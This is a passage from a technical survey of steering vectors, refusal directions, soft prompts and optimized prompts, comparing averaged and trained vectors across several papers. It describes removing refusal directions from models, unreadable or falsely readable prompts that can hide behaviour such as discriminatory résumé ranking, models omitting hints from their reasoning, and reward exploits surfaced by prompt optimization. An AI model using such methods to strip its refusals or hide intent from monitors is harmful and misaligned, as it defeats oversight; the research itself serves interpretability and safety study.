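2. Run the model on a question and its completion with $v$ added at that layer, and compute the loss $-\log p(y_i \mid x_i, v)$.
3. Move $v$ a small step against the gradient of the loss.
4. If $v$ has grown past a chosen length, shorten it.
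5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the loss is low enough or the budget of steps runs out.

Averaging needs texts that show the behavior and texts that don't, while training needs only a target text for the model to write. A single example can be enough, as in a method Dunefsky and Cohan introduced in 2025, but one example leaves most of the vector's thousands of entries undetermined.

The loss in step 2 covers the target behavior and nothing else. To protect other behavior, a developer can add a penalty computed on unrelated prompts $x'_j$:

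$$L(v) = -\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i, v) + \lambda \sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x'_j, v)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot \mid x'_j)\big).$$

The KL divergence measures how far the steered model's predictions have moved from the unsteered model's, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily training penalizes that shift. Averaging has no equivalent term, so the developer can only choose different texts, or test several averages and keep the one with the fewest side effects.

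### How perpendicular vectors can have the same effect

Adding a small enough steering vector $v$ to an activation changes an output score by about $g \cdot v$, where $g$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the activation. Suppose activations have three entries and $g = (1, 1, 0)$, so the effect is the sum of the first two entries of $v$. The vectors $(1, 1, \sqrt2)$ and $(1, 1, -\sqrt2)$ both have an effect of 2, but they are perpendicular, since their dot product is $1 + 1 - 2 = 0$. The $-2$ comes from their third entries, which don't affect the score.

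Gradient descent doesn't remove such idle components. If the target effect is 2 and the loss is $(v_1 + v_2 - 2)^2$, the gradient is

$$2(v_1 + v_2 - 2)\,(1, 1, 0).$$

The gradient's third entry is always zero, so $v_3$ keeps its starting value. Training from $(0, 0, \sqrt2)$ ends at $(1, 1, \sqrt2)$, and training from $(0, 0, -\sqrt2)$ ends at $(1, 1, -\sqrt2)$. Both runs reach a loss of zero. In a real model the gradient varies between examples, so training changes the vector along more directions, but $n$ steps of plain gradient descent can change it along at most $n$ directions, and the rest of the vector keeps its starting value.

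Averaged vectors also have idle components, because they include every difference between the two groups of texts, whether or not later layers respond to it. Suppose an averaged and a trained vector each have a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the useful direction $g$, and their other components are unrelated. The cosine similarity between them is then about $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$. In 4,096 dimensions, 0.2 is far above chance, but 0.04 is only 2.6 standard deviations above it, so the two vectors can look almost unrelated even though both clearly align with $g$.

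The optimizer's settings therefore affect the cosine. Penalizing the length of $v$ shrinks the idle components at every step, as does rescaling $v$ to a fixed length while the useful part grows. To find out how much of a trained vector is idle, one can retrain it from other random starting points and see which components recur.

The number of perpendicular vectors that share an effect can be large. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (2024) introduced a search with no target text, which trains a vector at an early layer to change later activations as much as possible on a single prompt. A follow-up to that work found about 800 mutually perpendicular vectors that made a model write code. One useful direction might account for all of them. If $g$ has length 1 and $v_1, \dots, v_n$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1, then

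$$\sum_{i=1}^n (g \cdot v_i)^2 \le 1.$$

If 800 mutually perpendicular vectors are equally well aligned with $g$, each can have a cosine with $g$ of at most $1/\sqrt{800}$, or 0.035. The vectors had length 20, so each had a component of at most 0.7 along $g$. The original vector worked at length 7, so it would have needed a cosine of only 0.1 to have the same effect. Adding different code vectors at layer 8 also produced activations at layer 16 that pointed in nearly the same direction, while adding random vectors did not.

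### Four ways to make a model mention a hint

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, compared averaged and trained vectors on a task related to oversight. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors option C. Models often follow such hints without mentioning them in their written reasoning, which makes the reasoning less useful to a human monitor. The steering vectors were supposed to make the models mention the hint. Nguyen and colleagues built them in four ways:

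- A difference of means between the model's own responses that mention the hint and those that don't, sorted by a judge model.
- A difference of means between template sentences that mention or ignore the hint.
- A vector trained to make the model write text that mentions the particular hint.
- A vector trained toward one fixed text, in which the model decides to consider the hints in the problem.

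On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, all four vectors raised the share of responses that mentioned the hint by 0.24 to 0.28 in Gemma-3 12B, a Google model. The first average raised it from 0.62 to 0.89. Among responses that chose the hinted answer, the share that did not mention the hint fell from 0.31 to 0.05. Accuracy fell by 0.07.

Across three models, the cosine similarity between an averaged and a trained vector never exceeded 0.04 in absolute value. The two trained vectors had cosine similarities of 0.23 to 0.43 with each other. The two averaged vectors had a similarity of 0.80 in Gemma-3 12B, but only 0.26 and −0.01 in the smaller models, so using templates instead of real responses could change an averaged vector as much as replacing averaging with gradient descent.

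Nguyen and colleagues conclude that similar behavior does not imply a shared direction. However, they measured the cosines on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while the large gains came from a different set. On GPQA, the first average raised mentions by only 0.06 in Gemma-3 12B, with a 90% interval of ±0.09. Steering made 22% of the responses start mentioning the hint and 16% stop, so most of the changes canceled out. It is unsurprising for vectors with little effect to be perpendicular. The GPQA and MMLU versions of the average have a cosine of 0.78, so the trained vectors are probably perpendicular to the average on MMLU too, but the paper does not include that measurement.

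The gain on MMLU also barely depended on strength. It was 0.28, 0.26 and 0.28 at strengths of 2.5, 5 and 7.5, although an effect proportional to $g \cdot v$ would have tripled. Either the effect had already leveled off at the lowest strength, or much of it doesn't depend on the vector's direction. Steering with a random vector of the same length would help distinguish these explanations, but the comparison did not include one.

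### Shared circuits for refusal

If dissimilar steering vectors work because they share a useful component, they should affect the same parts of the model. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) tested this for refusal. They compared a difference-of-means vector with two trained vectors, one trained to raise the probability of responses that show the wanted behavior and the other to favor those responses over contrasting ones. They applied all three at the layer where the difference-of-means vector worked best. The vectors' pairwise cosines in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B were 0.10 to 0.42, well above chance but far from the same direction.

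To trace a vector's effect, Cheng and colleagues treated the model as a graph. Its nodes are the attention heads, which move information between positions, and the MLPs, which process each position separately. An edge connects one node's output to a later node's input. For each edge, they estimated how much the model's next-token choice would change if only that edge carried its steered value. They assembled the most important edges into a circuit. For the averaged vector, about 10% of the edges reproduced 85% of the steering effect.

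Circuits for different vectors overlapped by about 90% or more, meaning that the larger circuit contained that share of the smaller one's edges. Two random circuits, each with 10% of the edges, would overlap by about 10%.

Two circuits that share most of their edges could still function differently, because the few edges that differ could be essential. Cheng and colleagues tested this by steering with one vector while letting only the edges in another vector's circuit carry the effect. They reset all other edges to their unsteered values. Every combination of vector and circuit preserved most of the effect, while a random circuit of twice the size preserved less than 10%.

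Part of the explanation is how attention heads process a vector. A head first selects which positions to read from, then multiplies what it reads by a fixed matrix and copies the result. When Cheng and colleagues held the first step at its unsteered values, the averaged vector lost only about 9% of its effect, compared with 64% when they held the copied content fixed. The steering vector works mainly by adding a nearly constant term to what each head copies, and the head's matrix determines which of the vector's components get through. In Gemma, the words most similar to one trained vector were meaningless fragments, but after the vector had passed through a certain attention head, they included "prohibition" and "forbidding". We would expect this if much of the vector has no effect and the matrix filters that part out.

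The swap test supports a shared route for these three vectors, but it is less clear that the route is specific to refusal. Cheng and colleagues studied no other behavior, so they can't rule out that any strong vector added at that layer would reach the output through many of the same edges. The circuit of a vector for an unrelated target, such as German, would be a useful baseline.

### One mechanism with many handles, or several mechanisms?

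In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) argue from vectors they trained that refusal depends on several distinct mechanisms. Earlier work had described it as depending on a single direction.

The loss used to train the direction has one term for how adding the direction affects refusal, another for how removing it does, and a KL penalty for changing the model's responses to harmless requests. The penalty seems to have reduced side effects. Removing the averaged direction lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, by an average of 5.6 points across seven chat models, while removing the trained direction lowered them by 3.1. The drop was about 40% smaller on average, with reductions ranging from 10% to 61% across models.

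Only the trained direction was penalized for side effects, so this comparison doesn't show that trained directions have fewer side effects in general. The two directions also weren't independent, because Wollschläger and colleagues optimized the trained direction to reproduce responses they had generated by steering the model with the averaged one.

They then looked for whole regions of working directions. A concept cone is the set of all combinations

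$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

where the $b_i$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 and every direction in the set affects refusal. They trained the $b_i$ together, computing the loss both on the $b_i$ and on random directions between them. All the models they tested had cones of up to five dimensions. Within one family of models, the larger ones supported larger cones.

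A single mechanism can produce a cone. If the whole effect is $g \cdot v$ for a single direction $g$ of length 1, we can choose five perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_5$ that each have a cosine of $1/\sqrt5$, or 0.45, with $g$. Every direction in the cone they span then has a cosine between 0.45 and 1 with $g$, so all of them push the output the same way. The weakest directions are the $b_i$, and they get weaker as the number of dimensions grows. Wollschläger and colleagues also found that the basis vectors tended to fail first and that the worst directions in a cone got worse as they added dimensions.

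Removing a direction is a harder test of whether a single mechanism explains the results than adding it. Suppose the refusal signal in an activation is $s$ times $g$. Removing the component along $v$ reduces the signal by $s(g \cdot v)^2$, which is only a fifth of the signal when $v$ is a $b_i$ in the five-dimensional cone. Yet removing single directions taken from these cones often had a large effect on refusal. This suggests more than one mechanism, unless refusal has a sharp threshold or small reductions add up because the removal is repeated at every layer.

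**Independent directions.** Wollschläger and colleagues also showed that perpendicular directions can interfere with each other. They trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the averaged one and found that removing either direction changed how strongly activations in later layers pointed along the other. They therefore proposed a stricter standard called representational independence, which requires that removing either direction leave the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. By penalizing violations during training, they found several directions in each model that approximately met this standard, though each new one had less effect than the last.

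In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of these directions together had more effect than removing one, and removing four or more had more effect than removing the average. Wollschläger and colleagues take this as evidence that the directions capture different aspects of refusal. But a single mechanism would produce the same result, because removing perpendicular directions reduces the signal by the sum of their shares.

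The independence result is harder to dismiss, because it shows that the model does not simply convert one direction into the other as activations pass through the layers. But it covers only those two directions. Both could still act through the same third direction that later layers use, much as the code vectors led to similar activations eight layers later.

A more decisive experiment would combine the two papers by running the swap test on representationally independent directions. If each direction's circuit could carry the other's effect, both would act through the same mechanism. Circuits that hardly overlapped and could not carry each other's effects would be good evidence for several mechanisms. Cheng and colleagues did not train their three vectors to be independent, so their result doesn't settle whether independent directions share a mechanism. The result may also depend on the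 layer, since separate routes early in a model can join before the output.

### When averages steer well

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that averaged steering vectors work better when the example pairs' activation differences point in similar directions. Braun's longer thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reports results for 36 datasets of assistant behaviors and personality traits in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering moved the model away from the wanted answer on about a third of test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

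The thesis also compares the length of a typical pair's difference with the length of the average difference. If every difference has length $\ell$ and their average is $m$, the mean cosine between a difference and $m$ is $\|m\|/\ell$. In the datasets where steering worked best, the individual differences were about twice as long as $m$, which corresponds to a mean cosine of about 0.5. In the datasets where it worked worst, they were more than four times as long, so the mean cosine was below about 0.25. The individual differences had similar lengths across datasets, but in the worst datasets they mostly canceled out when averaged.

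Training might not have made steering work on the hard datasets, because a trained vector also makes the same change to every input. If different questions need different changes, neither an averaged nor a trained vector will work well. Training could help if the disagreement is mostly in idle components and the useful direction is consistent. Braun steered only with averaged vectors, so the thesis doesn't show which case applies.

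The same experiments show that low cosines also occur between vectors made without gradient descent. Braun built averaged vectors from seven prompt styles, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer. Vectors for the same behavior had cosines from 0.07 to 0.86 with one another. They worked about equally well overall and mostly succeeded and failed on the same datasets, but their effects on individual questions were much less related, and for some pairs of styles were negatively correlated. Vectors with equal average gains, like the four hint vectors, can therefore change different responses.

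*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of steering methods. It used 500 concepts for each of four combinations of model and layer, in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 144 training texts per concept. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it. To measure steering, a judge model gave each response separate ratings from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings, so one low rating is enough to pull it down.

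| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Best finetuning method tested in both models | not tested | 0.741 |
| Vector trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained only to steer | 0.912 | 0.026 |

Averages were among the best at detecting concepts but steered far worse than prompts or finetuning. Their poor steering is more surprising than that of a probe, which is a filter, because the average is supposed to be the direction in which activations move. The training data may partly explain the result. A larger language model wrote the texts with the concept, while the Gemma model being steered wrote the texts without it, in response to a broader mix of instructions. The difference of means therefore also includes differences in author and subject. The same method steered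 far better in *CLaS-Bench*, where the averages came from much more text and the target was a whole language.

The vector trained only to steer came last, although its objective was the closest to the test. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from an overlapping team, suggests that the training procedure was at fault. The team trained vectors with essentially the same loss, but varied the steering strength at random during training and searched more widely for good settings. The average score on the same four sets of concepts rose from 0.026 to 0.65. A bad result for one trained vector is therefore weak evidence against trained vectors in general.

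The paper's new objective, reference-free preference steering (RePS), raised the score further, to 0.72. It trains on pairs of responses to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. The loss rewards the model for preferring the response with the concept when the vector is added, and the one without it when the vector's direction is removed. RePS beat prompting in only one of six settings, at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B. On Gemma-3 27B, it scored 1.27, compared with 1.55 for prompting.

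Prompting lost its advantage when users worked against it. Wu, Yu and colleagues tried to stop models from following 20 simple rules about their output while users' messages explicitly pushed the models to follow them. On Gemma-3 27B, subtracting a RePS vector scored 0.73 out of 2, compared with 0.28 for an instruction placed before the user's message and 0.14 for one placed after it. Users can argue against an instruction in the prompt but have no direct access to a vector applied inside the model.

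### Pathways the model may not use

A trained vector can steer a model without using the model's own representation of the target. Suppose the first entry of an activation tracks a concept but has no effect on later layers. The second entry is zero on all ordinary text, but changing it would affect later layers. The difference of means is then $(1, 0)$, and adding it does nothing to the model's behavior. Gradient descent instead finds $(0, 1)$, which controls the behavior through a dormant pathway, one that the model never uses on ordinary text.

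Makelov, Lange and Nanda raised this objection in 2023 against methods such as DAS, which swap coordinates between inputs along a trained direction. It might seem enough to insert only values that real inputs produce, as Emneby and colleagues did, but the example shows why it isn't. Take the direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$, a base activation of $(0, 0)$ and a source activation of $(1, 0)$. The source's coordinate along $v$ is $1/\sqrt2$, a perfectly ordinary value. Inserting it into the base gives

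$$(0, 0) + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,v = \left(\tfrac12, \tfrac12\right).$$

The second entry is now ½, a value it never takes on ordinary text. This dormant entry changes the output, although the difference between the inputs came from the idle first entry.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They attributed the illusions found in practice to the way their critics had trained and evaluated the directions. Almost any direction can be split into a part that later layers ignore and a part that they respond to, so such a split doesn't show that a direction is spurious. Whether it is spurious depends on whether the part with the effect also varies with the concept on ordinary text.

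The objection matters more for some uses of the vector than for others. Someone who only wants German answers may not care which pathway produces them, although the effect on unfamiliar inputs could be harder to predict. A vector that relies on a dormant pathway is much less useful for monitoring, because its active part doesn't change when the model starts using the concept by itself.

Two results suggest that trained vectors are often not purely dormant. In *AxBench*, the vector trained only to steer detected concepts with a score of 0.912, so its direction varies with the concept on ordinary text. This evidence is limited because simple word counts scored 0.914, the vector hardly steered, and its ability to detect could come from an idle part of it, like the first entry in the example. The shared circuits for refusal are more relevant because they involve vectors that steer effectively.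 If a trained vector relied on a separate dormant route, the averaged vector's circuit should not have been able to carry its effect. But a circuit consists of connections between whole model components, and a dormant direction could pass through the same connections as a normal one.

Wollschläger and colleagues tested more directly whether inputs can reach one of their independent directions. They searched for text that, when added to a prompt, would change how strongly the activations pointed along the direction, and found some that changed this substantially. Ordinary tokens can therefore reach the direction. But they found this text by optimization, as they did the direction, so the result doesn't show that the model uses the direction when processing text that people would normally write.

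## Written and learned prompts

Developers can write a prompt or use optimization to find one, and these learned prompts are often unreadable. One explanation is that a learned prompt expresses a meaning that no written prompt can. Another is that it expresses an ordinary meaning in an unfamiliar form.

### Training a soft prompt

A language model looks up each input token in its embedding matrix, a table with one vector of $d$ numbers for every token in the vocabulary. A written prompt of $n$ tokens therefore reaches the first layer as $n$ vectors from this table. A soft prompt replaces them with vectors $S = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$ that can hold any numbers. The developer can start with the embeddings of common words, for example, then place $S$ next to each embedded question and adjust it to reduce a loss $\ell(S)$, which falls as the wanted answers become more probable. This is the same kind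 of loss used to train a steering vector.

Llama-3.1-8B has 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary, which allows about $10^{102}$ written prompts of 20 tokens. Each is a point in the search space of a soft prompt with 20 vectors. The best soft prompt therefore has a training loss at least as low as that of the best written prompt of that length. This guarantee doesn't extend to new questions, because the larger search space also lets training fit quirks of the data. It also doesn't cover longer written prompts, which lie outside the space.

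### Nearest-word readings

The obvious way to read a soft prompt is to replace each vector with the nearest token in the embedding matrix. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed how little such a reading can guarantee. They trained soft prompts for five classification tasks on GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million parameters, and added a penalty for moving away from an arbitrary text:

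$$\ell(S) + \frac{\gamma}{n} \sum_{j=1}^n \|s_j - e_j\|^2,$$

where $e_j$ is the embedding of the text's $j$th token and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the penalty. They used 62 texts that had nothing to do with the tasks. Of these, 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large text corpus.

The penalty barely reduced accuracy. On movie reviews, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.9%, while the nearest-word readings matched the imposed text almost perfectly. Over all five tasks, the average relative loss in accuracy was below 2%. One prompt sorted news articles with 89.2% accuracy although it read as an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts, and another that graded movie reviews read as a line of C++ code. The imposed text could even describe a task that contradicted the real one. When Khashabi and colleagues imposed a correct description of the task instead,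 the prompts worked no better than with irrelevant text.

This is possible because a whole region of vectors shares the same nearest token, which leaves plenty of room for a vector that solves the task. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so identifying one takes less than 16 bits, while each vector in GPT-2 Large has 1,280 numbers. The effect was stronger in larger models, with a relative loss on movie reviews of 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2% in the largest.

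The experiment shows that the reading of a soft prompt can be false. It does not show that the readings of ordinary soft prompts are usually false, because training explicitly pulled these prompts toward irrelevant text. Even the possibility of a false reading is a concern when the prompt comes from someone else. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company selling a soft prompt that ranks résumés. The prompt's nearest words could describe a fair ranking even though the prompt discriminates against a minority.

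In the few printed examples, some of the words that differed from the imposed text were related to the task. In a prompt for grading movie reviews, "passive sheep" became "terrible sheep", and accuracy was 53.6% instead of 51.2%. In a prompt for news topics, one of the differing words was "Category". Others, such as "GoPro" in a prompt for movie reviews, had no obvious connection to the task. So a nearest-word reading may contain hints, but a reader who doesn't know the task can't easily tell them from noise.

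Akar tried the method without an imposed text, on the soft prompts that imitate the German steering vector. At strength 1, these prompts made Gemma-2-2B answer 29 of 30 questions in German. After Akar replaced each vector in the prompts with its nearest token, none of the answers were in German. Nearest words can therefore fail as a replacement even when nobody is trying to deceive. Khashabi and colleagues left open whether a better translation exists.

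### Translating soft prompts into sentences

A translation could use the model's own processing of the soft prompt instead of comparing vectors with the vocabulary. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, did this with a method called InSPEcT:

1. Run the model on the soft prompt and record the activations at one layer.
2. Run the model on a text that describes several other tasks and ends in placeholder tokens.
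3. Replace the placeholders' activations at a chosen layer with the recorded ones, and let the model continue the text.

If the model processes the soft prompt much like a task description, it should continue with a description of the task. For a prompt trained on movie reviews, Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". The best descriptions named all the class labels. Longer prompts and prompts with higher task accuracy tended to produce better descriptions.

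InSPEcT can also provide evidence that a soft prompt relies on superficial word cues. SNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. Certain words happen to occur more often with certain answers, so a model can score well by spotting them. Ramati and colleagues trained ten soft prompts on SNLI and had the model describe the features each one used. These words appeared more often in the descriptions after training than before. When a description contained such a word, the model also tended to choose the matching answer too often with that prompt.

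The descriptions do not work as replacements for the soft prompts, and Ramati and colleagues did not test whether editing a description and converting it back into a soft prompt would change the behavior. The method also depends heavily on the choice of layers. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) found that most of the 1,024 layer pairs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced nonsense. They picked the best pair by comparing its output with correct descriptions, which someone inspecting an unknown prompt would not have.

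Kongsomjit and colleagues instead trained a model to translate soft prompts into written instructions. They trained a soft prompt for each of several hundred language tasks, then finetuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to take a soft prompt as input and write the task's instructions. The training set had 539 tasks, with ten paraphrases of each instruction. On new tasks, they used the translations as prompts and scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. The soft prompts scored about 0.7 and the translations 0.22, or 32% of the soft-prompt score. InSPEcT's descriptions kept 13% of it.

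Translation adds little to the gap between soft prompts and ordinary instructions, so the 32% does not mean that two thirds of the content was lost. The tasks' original instructions scored only about 0.2 on the training tasks, and on new tasks a quarter of the translations matched or beat them. The comparison somewhat favors the translations, because Kongsomjit and colleagues generated ten per task and kept the one that worked best on the training examples.

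Formatting may explain part of the gap. If the reference answer is "B" and the model writes "The correct answer is B", the model's answer contains the whole reference, but only one of its five words matches, so a correct answer gets a ROUGE-L of 0.33. A soft prompt trained on hundreds of single-letter answers makes the model answer with a single letter. An instruction to reply with only the letter might do the same, so the low score doesn't show that the missing content can't be written down.

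A more serious weakness of the translator as a safety tool is that it is trained to produce the task's official instructions, whatever the soft prompt actually does. If one SNLI prompt relies on meaning and another on telltale words, the target text is the same for both, so training teaches the translator to ignore the difference. Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that it recovers the task but not how the prompt solves it. The translator's mistakes are also fluent. For a soft prompt that graded movie reviews, it described a task of sorting text into invitations, requests for retweets and other information.

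### Unreadable prompts made of real tokens

An optimizer can also search among real tokens. A common algorithm uses gradients at each step to shortlist replacements for single tokens, tests some of them and keeps the best. The result is a prompt that can be typed, though few people would think of writing it.

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, used this search to imitate ordinary prompts. They sampled 100 responses $d_i$ from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, to a prompt $q^*$. They then looked for a prompt $q$ that made the same responses as likely as possible. This minimizes an estimate of the KL divergence between the two prompts' outputs,

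$$\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} \big[\log p(d_i \mid q^*) - \log p(d_i \mid q)\big],$$

because the first term doesn't depend on $q$.

For the prompt "Describe the star formation process", the search returned a string that starts with "Produ" and ends in "cation of stars efect", with a KL divergence of 4.4 from the original. Given the same responses, GPT-4 produced "What leads to the creation of new stars?", with a divergence of 16.3. Over 100 prompts, the search came closer to the original than GPT-4 did in 92% of cases when it started from GPT-4's prompt, and in 54% when it started from arbitrary tokens. Adding a penalty for unnatural text made the results more readable but usually a worse match, although they still matched the original more closely than GPT-4's prompt in 81% of cases.

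These results show that a prompt can work without being readable, but not that unreadable prompts can express more than readable ones, since each one imitates a readable prompt whose own divergence is zero. Many of the prompts also worked on models not used in the search. A judge model gave the top rating to 75 of 100 responses from Gemini Pro and 62 of 100 from GPT-4, compared with 71 of 100 from Vicuna-7B, the model used in the search.

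Such prompts are also less opaque than they look. *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024) studied 208 unreadable ten-token prompts, each of which made Pythia-6.9B produce a particular continuation. One prompt for "attack the body's own tissues" contained "autoimmune" and "antibodies" and ended in "they". In general, the last token connected to the continuation about as naturally as in ordinary text. Some of the other tokens were keywords that only related words could replace, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". Many were fillers that hundreds of unrelated tokens could replace, and 73% of the prompts could be shortened without changing the continuation.

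Much of the strangeness therefore comes from leftover tokens. The search has to fill ten positions, and nothing makes it tidy up the ones that matter little, much as gradient descent leaves components in a steering vector that have little effect. Tokens mattered more in Melamed and colleagues' optimized prompts, where replacing one with the marker for unknown words usually changed the output more than it did in the original prompts. But they tried only one replacement, while Rakotonirina and colleagues tried 10,000. Their prompts also had to match a whole distribution of responses, which is more demanding than reproducing one continuation.

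### From a steering vector to a suffix and back

Akar used a similar token search to test whether text can reproduce the effect of a steering vector. The wanted result was the set of activations that appear after adding the German vector at four layers. Akar measured them at the chat markers between the question and the answer. For a question $x$ and a suffix $u$, the loss was

$$\sum_{k}\sum_{j} \|a_{k,j}(x, u) - t_{k,j}\|^2,$$

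where $a_{k,j}$ is the activation at layer $k$ and marker $j$, and $t_{k,j}$ is the target. A separate suffix of 20 tokens for each question made Gemma-2-2B answer 26 of 30 questions in German, compared with 27 for the vector itself. Llama-3.2-3B answered all 30 in German.

Matching activations worked better than searching for a suffix that made a fixed German opening sentence likely. That search produced German in only 37% of cases on Gemma-2-2B, though Akar tried just one opening sentence.

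To recover vectors from text, Akar subtracted the activations without the suffix from those with it, then added the difference as a steering vector. At strength 1, the average of the 30 recovered vectors produced German in 66.67% of cases, while each question's own vector did so in 50%. At strength 2, the figures were 80% and 63%.

Some of the effect probably disappears because the recovered vector changes only the activations at the markers, while the suffix stays in the context and the model can keep attending to it as it writes the answer. Averaging may help by canceling out quirks of single suffixes, but the difference at strength 1 is only five answers out of 30.

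Readable wording helped the suffixes generalize. A suffix trained on 20 questions worked on 73% of new questions in Gemma-2-2B, but on only 5% in the larger Gemma-2-9B. In another run, GPT-5.5 rewrote the suffix as fluent text halfway through the search, which then continued from the new version. The resulting suffix worked on 97% of new questions in the small model and 100% in the large one. Akar used different questions for the two tests on the large model, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The final activation match was about equally good in both runs, so the loss did not predict which suffix would transfer.

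### Searching in plain language

Prompts can also stay readable throughout a search if a language model proposes the changes. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) starts with a simple prompt and runs it on a few training examples. A language model then receives the prompt, a record of the run, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message. It diagnoses the problems and writes a new prompt. If the new prompt scores better on the same examples, it joins a pool of candidates. The next round starts from a candidate that is among the best on at least one validation example, which keeps the search from settling too early on a single approach.

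In one case, GEPA turned a one-line instruction for writing search queries into a page of advice. Part of the advice is to look for connected topics that the first search missed, with "Madeira archipelago population in 2011" as an example. An example this specific may be left over from the training data, but a reader can notice it and delete it. In a soft prompt, a reader could not easily find the same detail among thousands of numbers.

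Searching over readable prompts can also be effective. On six tasks with the open model Qwen3 8B, GEPA's written prompts outperformed GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights, by 6% on average, with up to 35 times fewer trial runs. GRPO had 24,000 runs and might have caught up with more.

A readable prompt can show a developer that a reward favors something unintended before they use that reward to train weights. Biddulph and Carroll tested this in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* by applying GEPA to three settings with rewards that a model could exploit. They reasoned that because the weights don't change, any strategy the search learns has to be in the prompt. The optimized prompts did describe the exploits in plain language, and deleting those passages before using the prompts helped.

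This works only if people and the model understand the text in the same way. GEPA keeps whatever wording scores well. *Beyond the Answer*, which applies a variant of GEPA to scientific reasoning, reports that gains often come from heuristics that suit one model and fail on others. A person may be able to read and follow such a prompt without understanding why it raised the score.

### New words and their definitions

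Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) combined written and learned prompts in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They added a new word to Gemma-3-4B's vocabulary and trained only the word's embedding, using requests such as "Give me a … answer" with the new word in the gap. The learned word is in effect a soft prompt of length one inside an ordinary sentence, so it can also appear in a question about its own meaning.

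For each learned word, the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms and had it answer twelve questions. A stronger model turned the answers into a written instruction. The researchers then replaced the learned word with a synonym or the instruction and measured how much of the effect remained. In the table, 0% is Gemma's default behavior and 100% is the behavior in the training examples.

| Concept | Learned word | Written instruction | Best synonym |
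|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing to answer | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Most of the average gap between the learned words and the instructions comes from "like". Without that row, the instructions average 92% and the learned words 90%. Gemma failed to describe the frequent use of "like", although it is easy to put into words. A description already existed, because Hewitt and colleagues had created the training examples by giving another model a written instruction for each concept.

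Two prompts can score equally well without meaning the same thing. The instruction for wrong answers tells the model, for example, to reply with a random word or a string of characters. The resulting answers are even more wrong than the training examples, but not necessarily in the same way. The instructions may also partly reflect the form of the questionnaire answers. The researchers suspect that the stronger model drew on Gemma's use of "like" in its answers rather than on a definition in them.

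Some of the synonyms were ordinary words with unexpected effects. Gemma produced "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and in Gemini 2.5 Flash the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym. Such synonyms weaken the case for readable prompts as a safeguard, because a prompt made entirely of familiar words could still contain an instruction that people don't recognize.

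### Is anything impossible to write down?

The claim that a learned prompt can do something no written prompt can is literally true. Only finitely many written prompts fit into a model's context window, so they produce finitely many output distributions. Changing a soft prompt gradually changes the output probabilities gradually, so soft prompts produce infinitely many distributions, some of which must fall between those that written prompts produce. But these differences could be far too small for anyone to notice.

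A more interesting version of the claim is that even the best written prompt performs noticeably worse than the soft prompt. This is hard to show, because nobody can try every written prompt. If a translation scores 0.22 and the soft prompt scores 0.7, the best written prompt scores at least 0.22 and might score 0.7. A failed search for a better written prompt doesn't rule that out either.

Even Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), who advocate new words in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, accept that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, though the description could be long and cumbersome. They argue that a single word is easier to use and combine with others, as "house" is in "houseboat". Their results on five concepts from AxBench, where written prompts had beaten steering vectors, fit this view. The learned words scored 1.79 out of 2 on average, and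 the responses used to train them, which came from written descriptions, scored 1.82.

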